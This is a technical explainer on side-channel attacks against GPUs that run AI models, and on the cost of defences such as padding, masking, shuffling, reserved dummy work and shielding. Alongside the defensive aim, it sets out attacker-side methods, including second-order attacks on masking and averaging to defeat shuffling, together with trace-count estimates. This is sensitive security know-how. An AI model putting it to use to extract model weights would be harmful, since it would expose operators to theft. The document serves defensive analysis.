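*Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) first showed why someone might want padding, using an attack on an image network running on an AMD graphics card. The input images were encrypted on their way to the card, so someone in control of the server could not see them but could measure how long each kernel took. From these times alone, a classifier told two types of image apart with 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The team suspected that the times differed because the GPU handled multiplications by zero faster. In preliminary tests, the attack was much weaker on Nvidia cards.

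Telekine removes this information by sending commands to the GPU on a fixed schedule. It splits or pads each data transfer to a standard size. When there is nothing to send, it sends dummy data or a command that does nothing. In the tests with neural networks, it sent 512 kernel commands every 15 milliseconds and 1 MB of data in each direction every 30 milliseconds, regardless of the images.

Training took 10% to 22% longer than on an unprotected local GPU. The fixed schedule caused less than half of this slowdown, adding 3 to 6 percentage points for the three networks tested. For ResNet-50, an image network, moving the control software to the customer's own computer added 10%, encryption raised the total to 15%, and the schedule raised it to 19%.

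The cost of answering requests depended much more on batch size. These are the times for ResNet-50 over a simulated internet connection:

| Images in the batch | Unprotected | With Telekine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 273 ms | 13.7 times |
| 8 | 42 ms | 270 ms | 6.4 times |
| 64 | 233 ms | 389 ms | 1.7 times |
| 256 | 988 ms | 1,195 ms | 1.2 times |

One image takes almost as long as eight because most of the time is spent waiting for scheduled commands and for data to cross the network. In a test over a real connection between Austin and Dallas, batches of 64 took at most 8% longer than without protection, but single images took up to ten times as long as without it. A service that batches many requests could accept the slowdown more easily than a chatbot whose user is waiting for the first word.

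Large batches can also help an attacker. With four types of image, the timing attack identified the type correctly 42% of the time for single images and 65.4% of the time for batches of 32 images of the same type, because the repeated work made small differences in time add up. The protection came from mixing different inputs rather than from the size of the batch. When only a quarter of the batch came from the type the attacker was trying to identify, accuracy fell to 29.3%, close to guessing.

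Hunt and colleagues exclude physical side channels from Telekine's protection. The server's software can't distinguish an empty command from a real one, but a power sensor or antenna probably could, because the GPU does almost no work for an empty command. Padding against physical attackers has to make the GPU perform dummy computation, which uses more GPU capacity than empty commands do.

### What padding would cost a language model

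Both the radio recordings and the timing attack across MIG partitions revealed the length of a language model's answers, so padding the answers is an obvious defence. If the longest allowed answer is 1,024 tokens and the average is 200, padding every answer to the maximum would require generating about five times as many tokens. The user could receive the real answer on time, but the GPU would have to keep generating the padding.

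Rounding each length up to the next power of two takes much less computation. An answer of 200 tokens becomes 256. If lengths are spread evenly between the steps, this adds about a third to the number of tokens. For answers of up to 1,024 tokens, an observer can then distinguish only 11 lengths instead of 1,024. The dummy tokens must pass through all the model's layers, or an observer will be able to tell from the signal where the real answer ended. The software also has to send the padded answer over the network, or anyone watching the traffic could count the real tokens.

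An operator can also pad the batch to a fixed size with dummy requests. If the batch has 32 places and 20 requests are waiting, the GPU processes 12 dummy requests alongside the real ones. If 40 requests are waiting, eight have to wait for the next free places. Filling empty places can take fairly little extra GPU time, because the GPU reads each weight once per pass for the whole batch. The extra time increases when the prompts are long or when arithmetic, rather than memory, limits the GPU's speed.

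Some models do different amounts of work for different inputs. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. To hide the choice completely, the GPU would have to run all the experts and discard the unneeded results. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this could make a model that normally uses 2 of 16 experts up to eight times slower.

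A busy server may already run most of the experts. If each of 32 tokens goes to 2 of 16 experts at random, any given expert has about a 1.4% chance of receiving no tokens. But some experts receive more tokens than others, so an observer might learn something from how long each one runs.

### Keeping idle units switched on

Chips save power by switching off circuits that no program is using. Turning a circuit back on takes time, and anyone who can measure the delay learns whether another program has used it recently. The GateBleed attack by Kalyanapu and colleagues exploits this delay in CPUs rather than GPUs. It targets Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), circuits that multiply matrices in some server CPUs.

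AMX powers down in stages while idle. When it is fully on, a multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles. From the deepest stage, it takes about 20,000 cycles, or roughly 10 microseconds. The attacker runs a program on the same CPU core as the victim's model and times one AMX multiplication of their own. A quick result means the model has just used AMX. The attacker needs no administrator rights and doesn't see the model's output.

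In a 2026 follow-up, *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues built a language model with a large and a small expert. The attack identified with 100% accuracy which expert had run when the two differed by at least eight layers. With a difference of two layers, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing. The team also made the model send familiar training examples mostly to the small expert, which let the attack judge with 81% accuracy whether a sentence had been in the training data. *GATEBLEED* calls these results upper bounds for the conditions tested.

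Ordinary padding did not stop the attack. It makes the shorter path through a model wait so that both paths take the same time. But AMX cools down during the wait, and the attacker measures AMX, so the padding would have to use AMX too.

The other defences fix the unit's power state or reset it, and the 2025 paper measured what each costs:

| Defence | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
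| Keep AMX fully on | Up to 12% | None |
| Hold it at the first power-saving stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Hold it at the second stage | 5% | 11.1% |
| Hold it at the deepest stage | None | 35% |
| Reset it when the CPU changes program, fewer than 10 times a second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Reset it when the CPU changes program, about 1,000 times a second | 11.6% | 30% |

According to a figure caption in the follow-up, deeper stages use more power, which contradicts these numbers. The 2025 version is more plausible, because a circuit draws less power when more of it is off.

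Resetting AMX between programs is the defence with the lowest overhead on a server that rarely switches programs. It blocks the attacks on models but not two other uses of the same delay, one from inside a web browser and one across a network. In June 2024 Lenovo released firmware that removed the deepest power-saving stages. According to the follow-up, attacks on models from the same machine still work after this update.

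Keeping a unit on hides only whether a program has used it recently. It doesn't hide the numbers that pass through the unit, so a probe could still pick up the weights.

Kalyanapu and colleagues leave open whether other accelerators leak in the same way. GPUs also switch off idle circuits, but their wake-up delays may be too small to measure or may not depend on another customer's work. An operator can check by timing the same short calculation after pauses of different lengths, then repeating the test while another program uses the GPU. If the times don't change, the operator has no reason to keep idle circuits on as a defence against this leak.

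## Splitting and shuffling the calculation

Noise makes a weight's signal harder to find, but an attacker with enough traces can average the noise away. Masking aims to remove the signal from each individual moment of a trace. The chip splits each secret number into random parts, calculates with each part separately and joins the results only at the end.

Suppose the secret weight is 37, the input is 5 and all the arithmetic is modulo 256, so numbers wrap round to 0 at 256. The GPU draws a random number, 200, as one part of the weight. The other part must be 93, because 200 + 93 = 293, which wraps round to 37.

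| Step | Calculation | Result modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply one part by the input | 5 × 200 = 1,000 | 232 |
| Multiply the other part by the input | 5 × 93 = 465 | 209 |
| Add the results | 232 + 209 = 441 | 185 |

The answer, 185, is 5 × 37. In the next run, the GPU splits 37 into new random parts, perhaps 14 and 23. Over many runs, each part takes every value from 0 to 255 equally often, whatever the weight is, so the signal from one part contains no information about 37. Adding the two results would expose the product, so a masked network keeps them separate and passes both to the next layer.

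### The price of two parts

A masked layer needs at least twice as many multiplications as an unmasked one. The number doubles when the chip splits only the weights or only the inputs in two. If it splits both in two, every part of the input has to multiply every part of the weight, which takes four multiplications for each original one. With three parts each, it takes nine. *Double Strike* (2026), a paper on attacks against such defences, therefore describes the overhead of masking as quadratic.

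Split weights also take up at least twice the memory. This slows the GPU most when a language model generates one token at a time for one user, because the GPU then spends most of its time reading weights. If reading the weights once takes 25 milliseconds, reading two parts, each as large as the original, takes 50 milliseconds. If the GPU also writes new parts back to memory on every pass, the total is about 100 milliseconds. A large batch spreads the extra time over many users.

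Reusing the same parts for more runs means writing new ones less often, but it makes the weight recoverable again. If an attacker needs 280,000 traces to recover an unmasked weight, and the parts stay the same for that many runs, the attacker can recover the parts 200 and 93 separately and add them to get the weight.

A designer can split the inputs instead. *MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019) does this in the first hardware design meant to protect a neural network from power attacks. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for both parts of the input. Attackers no longer know which numbers the weights multiply, so they can't predict the signal. The weights still travel from memory unsplit, and an attacker who has practised on an identical GPU might recognise some of them, though nobody seems to have measured that risk.

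### Signs, activation functions and floating point

Between layers, a network applies an activation function, often one that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The chip can't tell from either 200 or 93 alone whether their sum is positive, and it must not add them to find out.

Dubey and colleagues solved this with a chain of 19 small look-up tables that works through both parts one binary digit at a time and disguises each carried digit with a fresh random one. The result is split differently, so more tables must convert it before the next layer. Their network used the simplest kind of activation function, which keeps only the sign. Language models also use exponentials, divisions and square roots, which are harder to calculate on split numbers.

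Most language models use floating-point numbers, which can't be split as cleanly because they keep a limited number of significant digits and don't wrap round. Suppose a GPU splits a weight of 0.03 into 600 and −599.97. Near 600, a 16-bit floating-point number can change only in steps of 0.5, so the second part is rounded to −600 and the weight is lost. A smaller random number would preserve the weight but reveal something about its size.

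MaskedNet had a similar problem with whole numbers, because its circuit subtracted without wrapping round. Each pixel's brightness was between 0 and 255, and the circuit subtracted a random number in the same range. The difference was positive 75% of the time for pixels brighter than 128, but only 25% of the time for darker ones. The team rebuilt the sign circuit to draw nearly constant power, which a GPU's owner can't do, but could still detect the sign after about 40,000 traces.

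A GPU could run the model in whole numbers, but each part must then be wide enough to hold the largest total, not just one weight. A sum of 4,096 products of 8-bit numbers can range from about −66 million to 66 million, which takes 27 bits. Tensor Cores that accept 8-bit inputs would have to process each part in four slices. With split inputs, one multiplication would become eight, at least on paper.

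### Masked networks built so far

Most of the measured costs come from FPGA designs published between 2019 and 2022. *BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) masked the whole network, including the sign. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) added a faster masked adder. *ModuloNET* adapted the network to modular arithmetic, which wraps round, to make its calculations easier to split.

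Masking can also be done in ordinary software. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* measured the resulting slowdown. In *ARMOR*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) sped up the activation function and the step that chooses the final answer.

| Design | Hardware | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet, 2019 | FPGA | 2.3 times the clock cycles, 2.7 times the look-up tables |
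| BoMaNet, 2020 | FPGA | 3.5% more time, 5.9 times the circuit area |
| Faster adder by Dubey and colleagues, 2021 | FPGA | 4.7 times the product of area and time, down from 5.4 |
| ModuloNET, 2022 | FPGA | 42.6% fewer look-up tables than earlier masked designs |
| *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks*, 2022 | Software | About 2 to 5 times slower |
| ARMOR, 2026 | Software on a CPU | 42% better performance than earlier masked software |

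The MaskedNet figures come from the paper's measurements. Its abstract seems to swap them, giving 2.8 times the latency and 2.3 times the area.

Masking would likely slow a GPU by much more than BoMaNet's 3.5%. BoMaNet stayed fast because extra circuits worked on several of the longer masked additions at once, finishing one every clock cycle. A GPU's owner can't add circuits, so most of the extra work would take extra time. The fivefold slowdown at the upper end of the software results is probably a better guide, though still a rough one.

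These networks are also tiny. The one in *ARMOR*'s published code has about 407,000 one-bit weights, whereas Llama 3.2 1B has more than a billion 16-bit weights. Nobody seems to have published a masked neural network on a GPU, or a masked large language model on any hardware. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) argues that effective masking needs custom circuits, which general-purpose accelerators lack.

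Even correct masking software can leak if its author doesn't fully control the chip. Suppose the secret is 0110 and its parts are 1100 and 1010, which differ exactly where the secret has a 1. If the chip overwrites one part with the other in a register, two digits flip, and the attacker learns that the secret contains two ones. In *Masking Out of Order*, Desmet, Kundu and Verbauwhede (2026) measured power leaks from masked cryptographic software on CPUs that reorder instructions. On a GPU, the compiler and the scheduler would determine where and when one part overwrites the other.

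Heat can also undermine masking. *Bake It Till You Make It* tested masked networks on FPGAs and reported that extreme temperatures can make the parts leak together even in a correct design. Data-centre GPUs run hot, but nobody seems to have tested this effect on them.

### Attacks that combine several moments

Masking protects each moment of a trace separately, so an attacker can combine moments. Suppose a chip splits a secret bit into two parts that are equal if the bit is 0 and different if it is 1. The chip handles the parts at different moments, and the signal at each moment equals the value of the part, so it averages 0.5 at both moments whatever the secret bit is. The attacker subtracts that average from each signal and multiplies the two differences.

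| Secret bit | Possible parts | Differences from the average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | −0.5 and −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | +0.5 and +0.5 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | −0.5 and +0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | +0.5 and −0.5 | −0.25 |

The sign of the product reveals the bit. Combining two parts in this way is a second-order attack, and three parts require a third-order attack.

Dubey and colleagues tried this on MaskedNet. An ordinary correlation attack succeeded after 200 traces with the random numbers switched off, but failed even with 100,000 when they were on. A second-order attack succeeded after about 3,700 traces with the random numbers on, so on that low-noise test board the attacker needed only about 18 times as many traces to defeat masking.

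The gain is much larger on a noisy chip, because multiplying two noisy signals also multiplies their noise. If the signal from each part has a correlation of ρ with the attacker's prediction, the product of d parts has a correlation of roughly ρᵈ. The earlier rule of 28/ρ² traces then becomes

traces needed ≈ 28 / ρ²ᵈ

For MaskedNet, 200 traces imply a ρ of about 0.37, so the formula predicts 1,500 traces for two parts. The measured number, 3,700, is of the same order of magnitude. The table compares that board with a noisier chip, where ρ is 0.01 and the attacker collects 1,000 traces a second.

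| Parts | Multiplications, if weights and inputs are both split | Traces at ρ = 0.37 | Traces at ρ = 0.01 | Recording time at ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 1 | 200 | 280,000 | Under 5 minutes |
| 2 | 4 | 1,500 | 2.8 billion | 32 days |
| 3 | 9 | 11,000 | 28 trillion | About 890 years |

Splitting each weight into more parts increases the attacker's work exponentially and the defender's computation quadratically. Noise makes this masking more effective. Doubling the noise variance doubles the number of traces an attacker needs to recover an unmasked weight, but quadruples the number needed for a weight split into two parts.

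A GPU may also lose some of this gain. In the ideal case, Kraken's method of combining 16 registers cuts the number of traces needed to recover an unmasked weight to a sixteenth. For a weight split into two parts, it would cut the number to 1/256 if all 16 calculations used the same split. The chip could prevent this by splitting the weight separately for each calculation, but it would then need far more random numbers and could no longer share one copy of the weight.

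The attacker also has to find the right pair of moments. A trace of 400,000 samples, as in the attack on the Jetson Nano, contains 80 billion pairs. Practising on an identical device where the random numbers are known would narrow the search.

### Changing the order

Shuffling randomises the order in which the chip uses the numbers, without splitting them. A weighted sum is the same whatever order the chip adds the products in, so software can choose a new order for every run. As a result, only some of the attacker's traces show the target weight at any given point in the run.

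If a calculation runs its N steps in random order, the target falls on a given step in one trace out of N. Its correlation at that step drops from ρ to ρ/N, so the attack needs N² times as many traces. Dubey and colleagues combined shuffling with masking in the FPGA network in their 2021 paper, and they claim this N² increase for it. A second-order attack on the network still failed after 3 million traces.

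An attacker can undo much of this protection by adding up the signal from all N steps, since the target is always among them. The sum contains the target's signal once and the noise of N steps, so the correlation falls only to ρ/√N. The attack then needs N times as many traces, rather than N² times.

| Attack on a calculation with 100 steps | Traces needed |
|---|---|
| Fixed order | 300,000 |
| Shuffled, attacker looks at one step | 3 billion |
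| Shuffled, attacker adds up all the steps | 30 million |

These figures are for an attacker who can predict the signal at every step. When a chip keeps a running total, shuffling also changes the total that each product is added to, which makes the signal harder to predict. The averaged attack would then need more than 30 million traces.

The random order can itself leak. Dubey and colleagues randomised only the starting point and kept the normal order after it, so an attacker who can spot the start in a trace can put the whole trace back in order. Software usually shuffles with the Fisher-Yates algorithm, which swaps each item with a randomly chosen one. The algorithm uses a division to choose that item, and earlier researchers showed that the division's power signal reveals the choice.

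Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025), in *Make Shuffling Great Again*, masked the choice and avoided the revealing division. On a small ARM processor, their method took 4% longer than ordinary shuffling for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49% longer for a layer of 1,000. They cite an estimate that an attack on a shuffled network with layers of only 15, 10 and 10 neurons would take about 47 million measurements.

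### Shuffling on a GPU

That processor does its multiplications in sequence, whereas a GPU does many at once. A GPU still builds long sums in steps, though, and could take those steps in random order, so Kurian and colleagues go too far when they say this parallelism makes shuffling incompatible with GPUs. Shuffling can't vary the order of operations that happen at the same moment, so N is the number of steps rather than the number of multiplications.

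Memory also limits how finely a GPU can shuffle. Nvidia GPUs fetch data in chunks of 32 bytes, enough for 16 weights of 16 bits. If software picked weights one by one in random order, the GPU might fetch 16 times as much data as it used. Shuffling whole chunks avoids that waste, but a row of 4,096 weights has only 256 chunks. Against an attacker who adds up all the positions, the gain would in theory be about 256-fold. Floating-point totals would also vary slightly from run to run, because rounding depends on the order of addition. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much GPU capacity shuffling takes up.

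An attacker can correct for the natural variation in a GPU's timing by lining up the traces, as the *BarraCUDA* team did, so this variation cannot replace shuffling. Shuffling changes which weight the chip uses at each step, so lining up the traces is not enough to defeat it. Neither masking nor shuffling within a layer hides the order of the layers from ModelSpy.

Some recent work aims to add randomness with less overhead. *MACPruning* (2025) randomly skips some operations on small devices, with negligible overhead. In January 2026, *Double Strike* reported an attack that breaks this defence.

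Kurian and colleagues trained several interchangeable versions of a layer's weights and chose one at random for each run. They tested this on Google's Edge TPU, a small AI accelerator. The Edge TPU can't skip calculations, so for convolutional layers it had to calculate every version in random order and discard all but one result. With three versions of the first two layers of an image network, the time per image rose from 19.5 to 62.0 milliseconds.

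In return, the peak t value in the leakage test fell by 71% in the first layer and 49% in the second. Because t grows with the square root of the number of traces, a tester would need about 12 times as many traces to see the same leak in the first layer and about 4 times as many in the second. That is a modest gain for tripling the running time, although hardware that can choose between versions without calculating them all should run faster. Any combination of versions works, so an attacker still needs to recover only one version of each layer, however many there are.

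## Deciding how much GPU capacity to give up

Noise, padding, masking and shuffling all use computing time, memory or electricity that an operator could otherwise sell. Sometimes a lock or a metal door gives better protection for less money, and sometimes no amount of GPU capacity would help. An operator can find out by working through these steps in order:

1. Name the secret, and how long it stays useful to a thief.
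2. Find the closest access level that a likely attacker can reach.
3. Estimate what attacks at that level can do today, on hardware like the operator's own.
4. Price the measures that use no GPU capacity, such as guards, shielding, disabled telemetry and more frequent key changes.
5. Compare the cost of a reserve with the extra delay or denial it would add.

Many operators can stop before the last step, because a defence that takes up less GPU capacity already keeps the attacker out or because the attacker doesn't depend on the GPU's signals.

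For those who reach it, a simple test shows whether delay is worth anything. Suppose an attacker needs time T to record enough traces, and a reserve multiplies the number of traces by k. If the secret stays useful for a time L, the reserve changes the outcome only when

T < L < k × T

In the earlier example of a GPU with 100 busy SMs, switching 10 of them to dummy work gave a k between 1 and 1.9. At 1.9, a 40-minute attack would take 76 minutes, which is long enough to protect a key that the operator changes every hour. The delay would not protect a key that lasts a day, and a key that lasts half an hour would expire before even the 40-minute attack finished. Changing the hourly key every half hour would therefore give the same protection without using any GPU capacity.

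Weights can't be changed so easily. If a company replaces its model every 90 days, a defence that makes attacks take 1.9 times as long (k = 1.9) helps only against an attack that would take between 47 and 90 days without it.

*FRP-52*, a proposal on a Flashbots research forum, applies similar reasoning to chip design. It compares the minimum number of traces needed to reveal a secret with the product of a design's area, power and delay. The aim is a design that resists attack until keys and certificates expire.

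The reserve must also be worth its price:

yearly cost < value of the secret × reduction in the yearly chance of theft

For weights worth $1 billion, a reserve that costs $17.5 million a year has to lower the annual chance of theft by at least 1.75 percentage points to be worth it. If the chance of theft through a side channel was only 1% a year, even a reserve that prevented every such theft would cost too much. Nobody can calculate these chances with any confidence, but the formula shows how large a reduction the operator would have to expect to justify the reserve.

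### Throughput, energy and the site's power limit

An operator who reserves a tenth of a GPU's SMs or time for dummy work may get a tenth less useful work from it. Dummy work that runs only in gaps between real work needn't slow the real work, but it uses electricity. If the site has no spare power, the operator may have to run fewer GPUs.

If each GPU normally averages 700 W and the operator holds its power draw at a constant 900 W, it uses 29% more energy (900 / 700 ≈ 1.29). The cost depends on how much power the site's planners allowed for each GPU. The table is for 10,000 GPUs, with electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and an illustrative $2 for each lost GPU-hour. It excludes cooling.

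| | Planners allowed 900 W per GPU | Planners allowed the 700 W average |
|---|---|---|
| Power available to the GPUs | 9 MW | 7 MW |
| GPUs that can run at 900 W | 10,000 | 7,778 |
| Extra electricity for the whole site | 29% | None |
| Fewer GPUs | None | 22% |
| Yearly cost | $1.4 million | $39 million |

The same filler costs about 28 times as much at the site with no spare power. An operator bears only one of the two costs, so they shouldn't be added together. At the 7 MW site, total consumption stays the same and the cost is lost output.

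Planners may also choose a figure in between. If they allowed 800 W per GPU, levelling at 900 W would reduce the number of GPUs by 11%.

Real sites often have some slack. The cluster in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* started with a limit of 960 W for each GB200 GPU, so a constant 900 W would fit. But its engineers found they could probably raise the limit and gain 2% to 3% in performance. Levelling would use up some of that slack, so even there it would give up some potential performance.

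Levelling a GPU's power draw can also save money. Operators often cap GPU power until they trust a job's power profile, according to Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*. An operator who levels the draw to help the grid may be able to lift the cap, with any protection against side-channel attacks as a by-product.

A battery can smooth out the power draw without any dummy work. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, combined filters with energy storage in a rack, so that the GPUs' sudden power swings no longer reach the supply outside the rack. They tested a 10 kW prototype and say it wastes no energy and needs no change to the training software.

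Jensen and colleagues designed their battery system to meet grid limits rather than to hide information, and a power pattern that is harmless to the grid may still reveal what the GPUs are doing. A battery also gives no protection against a sensor placed between it and the GPU. Still, an operator worried only about the building's power meter should get a quote for batteries before spending GPU capacity on filler.

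### What a 10% reserve costs

Setting aside 10% of 10,000 GPUs removes 1,000 GPUs from service. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs

1,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 = $17.5 million a year

By the autumn of 2026, $2 an hour was a low price. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian article on GPU rents, cites market data from Silicon Data showing that in August an H100 rented for $2 to $3 an hour and a B200 for about $5.50 to $5.80.

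Customers who rent by the hour pay more. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its hourly rates on 1 October to $4.50 for an H100 and $9.50 for a B300, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. That report relies on a customer notice that users shared online.

Long contracts are cheaper. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that a company in east China quoted about 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour (roughly $2.10 at 7 yuan to the dollar), though nobody had yet signed the contract.

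| Price | Per GPU-hour | 1,000 GPUs for a year |
|---|---|---|
| H100, five-year quote in east China | About $2.10 | $18 million |
| H100, market rate in August 2026 | $2 to $3 | $17.5 million to $26 million |
| H100, Nebius by the hour | $4.50 | $39 million |
| B200, market rate in August 2026 | $5.50 to $5.80 | $48 million to $51 million |
| B300, Nebius by the hour | $9.50 | $83 million |

An operator should value reserved GPUs at the income it would lose, which may be well below the list price, and recalculate often. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H200 rents had risen 160% since January, so a reserve of H200s cost 2.6 times as much as at the start of the year. Estimates of the increase differ, though. The same report has B200 rents up 120%, while Silicon Data's figures imply a rise of less than 20% by August.

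### What shielding costs

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (MIRI, 2026) estimates the price of shielding eight racks of Nvidia GPUs. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI. Its design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around the racks, with filters on the power cables and jammers and sensors inside. The parts would cost about $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks.

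Each enclosure holds eight such racks, or 576 GPUs, so 10,000 GPUs need 18 enclosures, at a one-time total of $0.6 million to $2.7 million. At the Nebius rate, a 10% reserve of B300s would cost as much as the most expensive version in 12 days.

The comparison makes shielding look cheaper than it is. MIRI's estimate comes from a three-week study, assumes mass production and covers only parts. It leaves out guards and inspections, which MIRI expects to cost more than the enclosure. Electronic Design's *Building a Shielded Room Is Not Construction 101* warns that a room made with cheap materials such as foil and conductive paint takes almost as much labour as a bolt-together room. The buyer also needs a shielded door and vents.

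MIRI's design is also meant for a different threat, which is the owner of a data centre secretly sending data past the inspectors of an AI treaty. It tolerates a leak of a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, leaking 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take a twentieth of a second. An operator who has to protect keys from a hidden transmitter therefore needs a better enclosure than the one MIRI priced.

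In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for racks with 100 dB of shielding, but they leave open whether a reduced specification would be enough.

However, even a large error would not reverse the result. In the case least favourable to shielding, H100s cost $2 an hour and each rack holds only 32 of them. The 10,000 GPUs would then need 40 enclosures, whose parts would cost up to $6 million, while the reserve would cost $88 million over five years. The finished shielding would have to cost about 15 times MIRI's highest figure before the reserve became cheaper.

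Weakening a signal tenfold can multiply the number of traces an outside attacker needs by 100, while reserving 10% of GPU capacity might not even double it.

### A device in a customer's hands

Suppose a company sells a camera that runs an image network on a small GPU. The network is adapted from a public one, and only a few layers contain the company's own weights. The buyer can open the camera and hold a probe to the chip for as long as he likes, so guards and shielding don't help. Published attacks have recovered the weights of one or two layers on such hardware, which could be all this buyer needs.

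Keeping the private layers on a server protects them with the least loss of GPU capacity. If the camera has to work without a network, reserving part of its GPU for defence becomes a serious option.

Suppose the camera takes 30 images a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each, and the network needs 20. The private layers take 3 of those 20 milliseconds. If masking makes them five times slower, they take 15 milliseconds and the whole network takes 32. The GPU still keeps up with the camera, so the company loses no throughput. The only drawback is higher energy use, because the GPU is busy for 60% longer, which may matter if it runs on a battery.

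In return, masking makes the attack take much longer. Suppose the attacker records one trace per image and the correlation is 0.01. Without masking, the attack needs 280,000 traces, which take about 2.6 hours to record. With each weight split into two parts, it needs an estimated 2.8 billion traces (see the previous section), which take about three years. If the same 12 milliseconds were instead used for noise that doubled the number of traces, the attack would take just over 5 hours.

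This assumes that masking works on a GPU as it does on simpler chips, which nobody seems to have shown. An attacker may also be able to run the network faster than the camera does. The spare time could easily disappear too. At 40 images a second, each image gets 25 milliseconds, so masking would make the camera drop frames. The company would then have to choose between a faster chip, a slower camera and an unprotected model.

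### A rented server in someone else's building

A customer who rents a server can't control who has physical access to it. If they don't trust the operator, the attacker with the most access is a technician who can open the case and attach a device like DDRop to the memory bus. This access is already enough for a complete attack, because the technician can forge an attestation and trick the customer into handing over the key to the model.

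In this case, the customer should give up no GPU capacity and spend the money on a better site, a list of approved machines or a contract that controls who may open the racks. If none of these is available, the customer should not put valuable weights on the server.

The answer is the opposite for a customer who trusts the operator and worries only about other customers. Renting one slice of an H100 exposes them to the timing leak that Gu and colleagues found between MIG partitions. Renting the whole GPU prevents this leak, rather than just slowing it, because no other customer shares the card. The protection therefore doesn't depend on how long the secret stays useful. The cloud company must still stop other customers from reading the card's power sensors.

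Nvidia lets operators divide an H100 into as many as seven slices. If a slice costs a seventh of Nebius's $4.50 hourly price, a customer who needs only one pays an extra $3.86 an hour, or about $34,000 a year, to take the whole GPU. The customer can recover part of that by running its own less sensitive jobs in the other six. This may be worthwhile for a company that hides which model it uses, or how long its answers are, but probably not for one that openly serves a public model to an undemanding audience.

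### A guarded data centre with a frontier model

For a company with its own guarded site and a model worth billions, Thiergart and colleagues assume a far stronger attacker, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker might place a receiver next door, recruit an employee or tamper with hardware before delivery.

Reserved capacity does little against a receiver, an employee with a probe or a bus tap, or a planted circuit. Shielding is a cheaper defence against the receiver, and vetting, escorts and the two-person rule address the employee. A planted circuit could send out a key despite some extra noise, but it would need a fast connection to send out the weights. The SL5 draft deals with that separately, by calling for hardware that physically limits how much data can leave the machines holding the model, so that copying the weights would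 take too long.

Reserving 10% of 10,000 B300s would cost the company up to $83 million a year, and the reserve would slow down an attack that may not exist. No published attack has read a whole model from a data-centre GPU at any distance.

A better attack could change that. Suppose a team learned to read a model's weights from outside the building in 60 days, and the company replaced its model every 90 days. A reserve with a k of 1.4 would lengthen the attack to 84 days, which would still let it finish before the model was replaced, while a k of 1.9 would lengthen it to 114 days and protect the model. But if the attacker could record ten servers with the same weights at once, the 114 days would shrink to about 11, and the reserve would no longer protect the model. A shield that made the signal ten times weaker could lengthen the original 60-day attack to 16 years.

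A reserve at such a site is therefore easiest to justify as a temporary measure. A company that moves into a leased hall may have to wait a year or more for shielding, but it can start dummy work within a few days.

### Has anyone proposed a fixed reserve?

No AI developer, security standard or policy proposal appears to have publicly called for setting aside a specific share of GPU capacity to defend against side-channel attacks. A company might do so without announcing it.

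The most closely related documents recommend spending money on other measures. Thiergart and colleagues rely on shielding, power conditioning and tamper protection. IAPS wants governments to fund research on hardening AI chips against side channels, perhaps through programmes like those of DARPA, the American military's research agency. MIRI wants noise generated by separate jammers rather than by the GPUs.

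Researchers have suggested running extra GPU work as noise without saying how much, as Xiao and colleagues did with their dummy models. Aldeen, Liang and colleagues built EMMasker, a program that makes a GPU draw extra graphics so that an eavesdropper can't tell from the GPU's radio signal which website someone is visiting. This is the closest existing work to reserving GPU capacity for noise, but a web page and a language model load a GPU in very different ways.

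The main argument for a fixed reserve is that software can switch it on at once, even on machines that nobody can shield. The SL5 draft is meant to let AI companies reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, and a reserve could help protect them for part of that time. Noise is also more useful to an operator who masks the weights.

However, GPUs are an expensive way to generate noise. The operator pays for the reserved capacity every hour but buys a jammer only once. MIRI expects a jammer's signal to be orders of magnitude stronger than the racks' normal emissions, and the metal enclosure keeps that signal from disturbing anyone outside. Reserving a fixed share of capacity can also give a false sense of safety, since 10% may have no effect on one GPU and be more than enough on another.

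Nobody seems to have published how many more traces an attacker needs when an operator reserves 5%, 10% or 20% of a data-centre GPU, which is the measurement that would settle the argument over how much capacity to give up. The closest evidence is discouraging. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* reports that disguising training as inference reduced throughput by 28% to 69%, and that an electrical-current sensor still usually recognised the training.

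Better evidence may come soon. MATS's recruitment page *Gabriel Kulp* offers research fellows a data-centre GPU with an oscilloscope on its power supply and an electromagnetic probe near the chip. They may study countermeasures as well as attacks. Kulp runs Intelligence Security Laboratories, a non-profit that works on securing the most sensitive AI data centres.

### Common errors

Adding noise by running dummy work on the GPU doesn't protect against a bus tap, because the tap copies digital signals from the wires of the CPU's memory and the dummy work doesn't change them. DDRop's $159 circuit board would work equally well if an operator gave up half of every GPU to noise.

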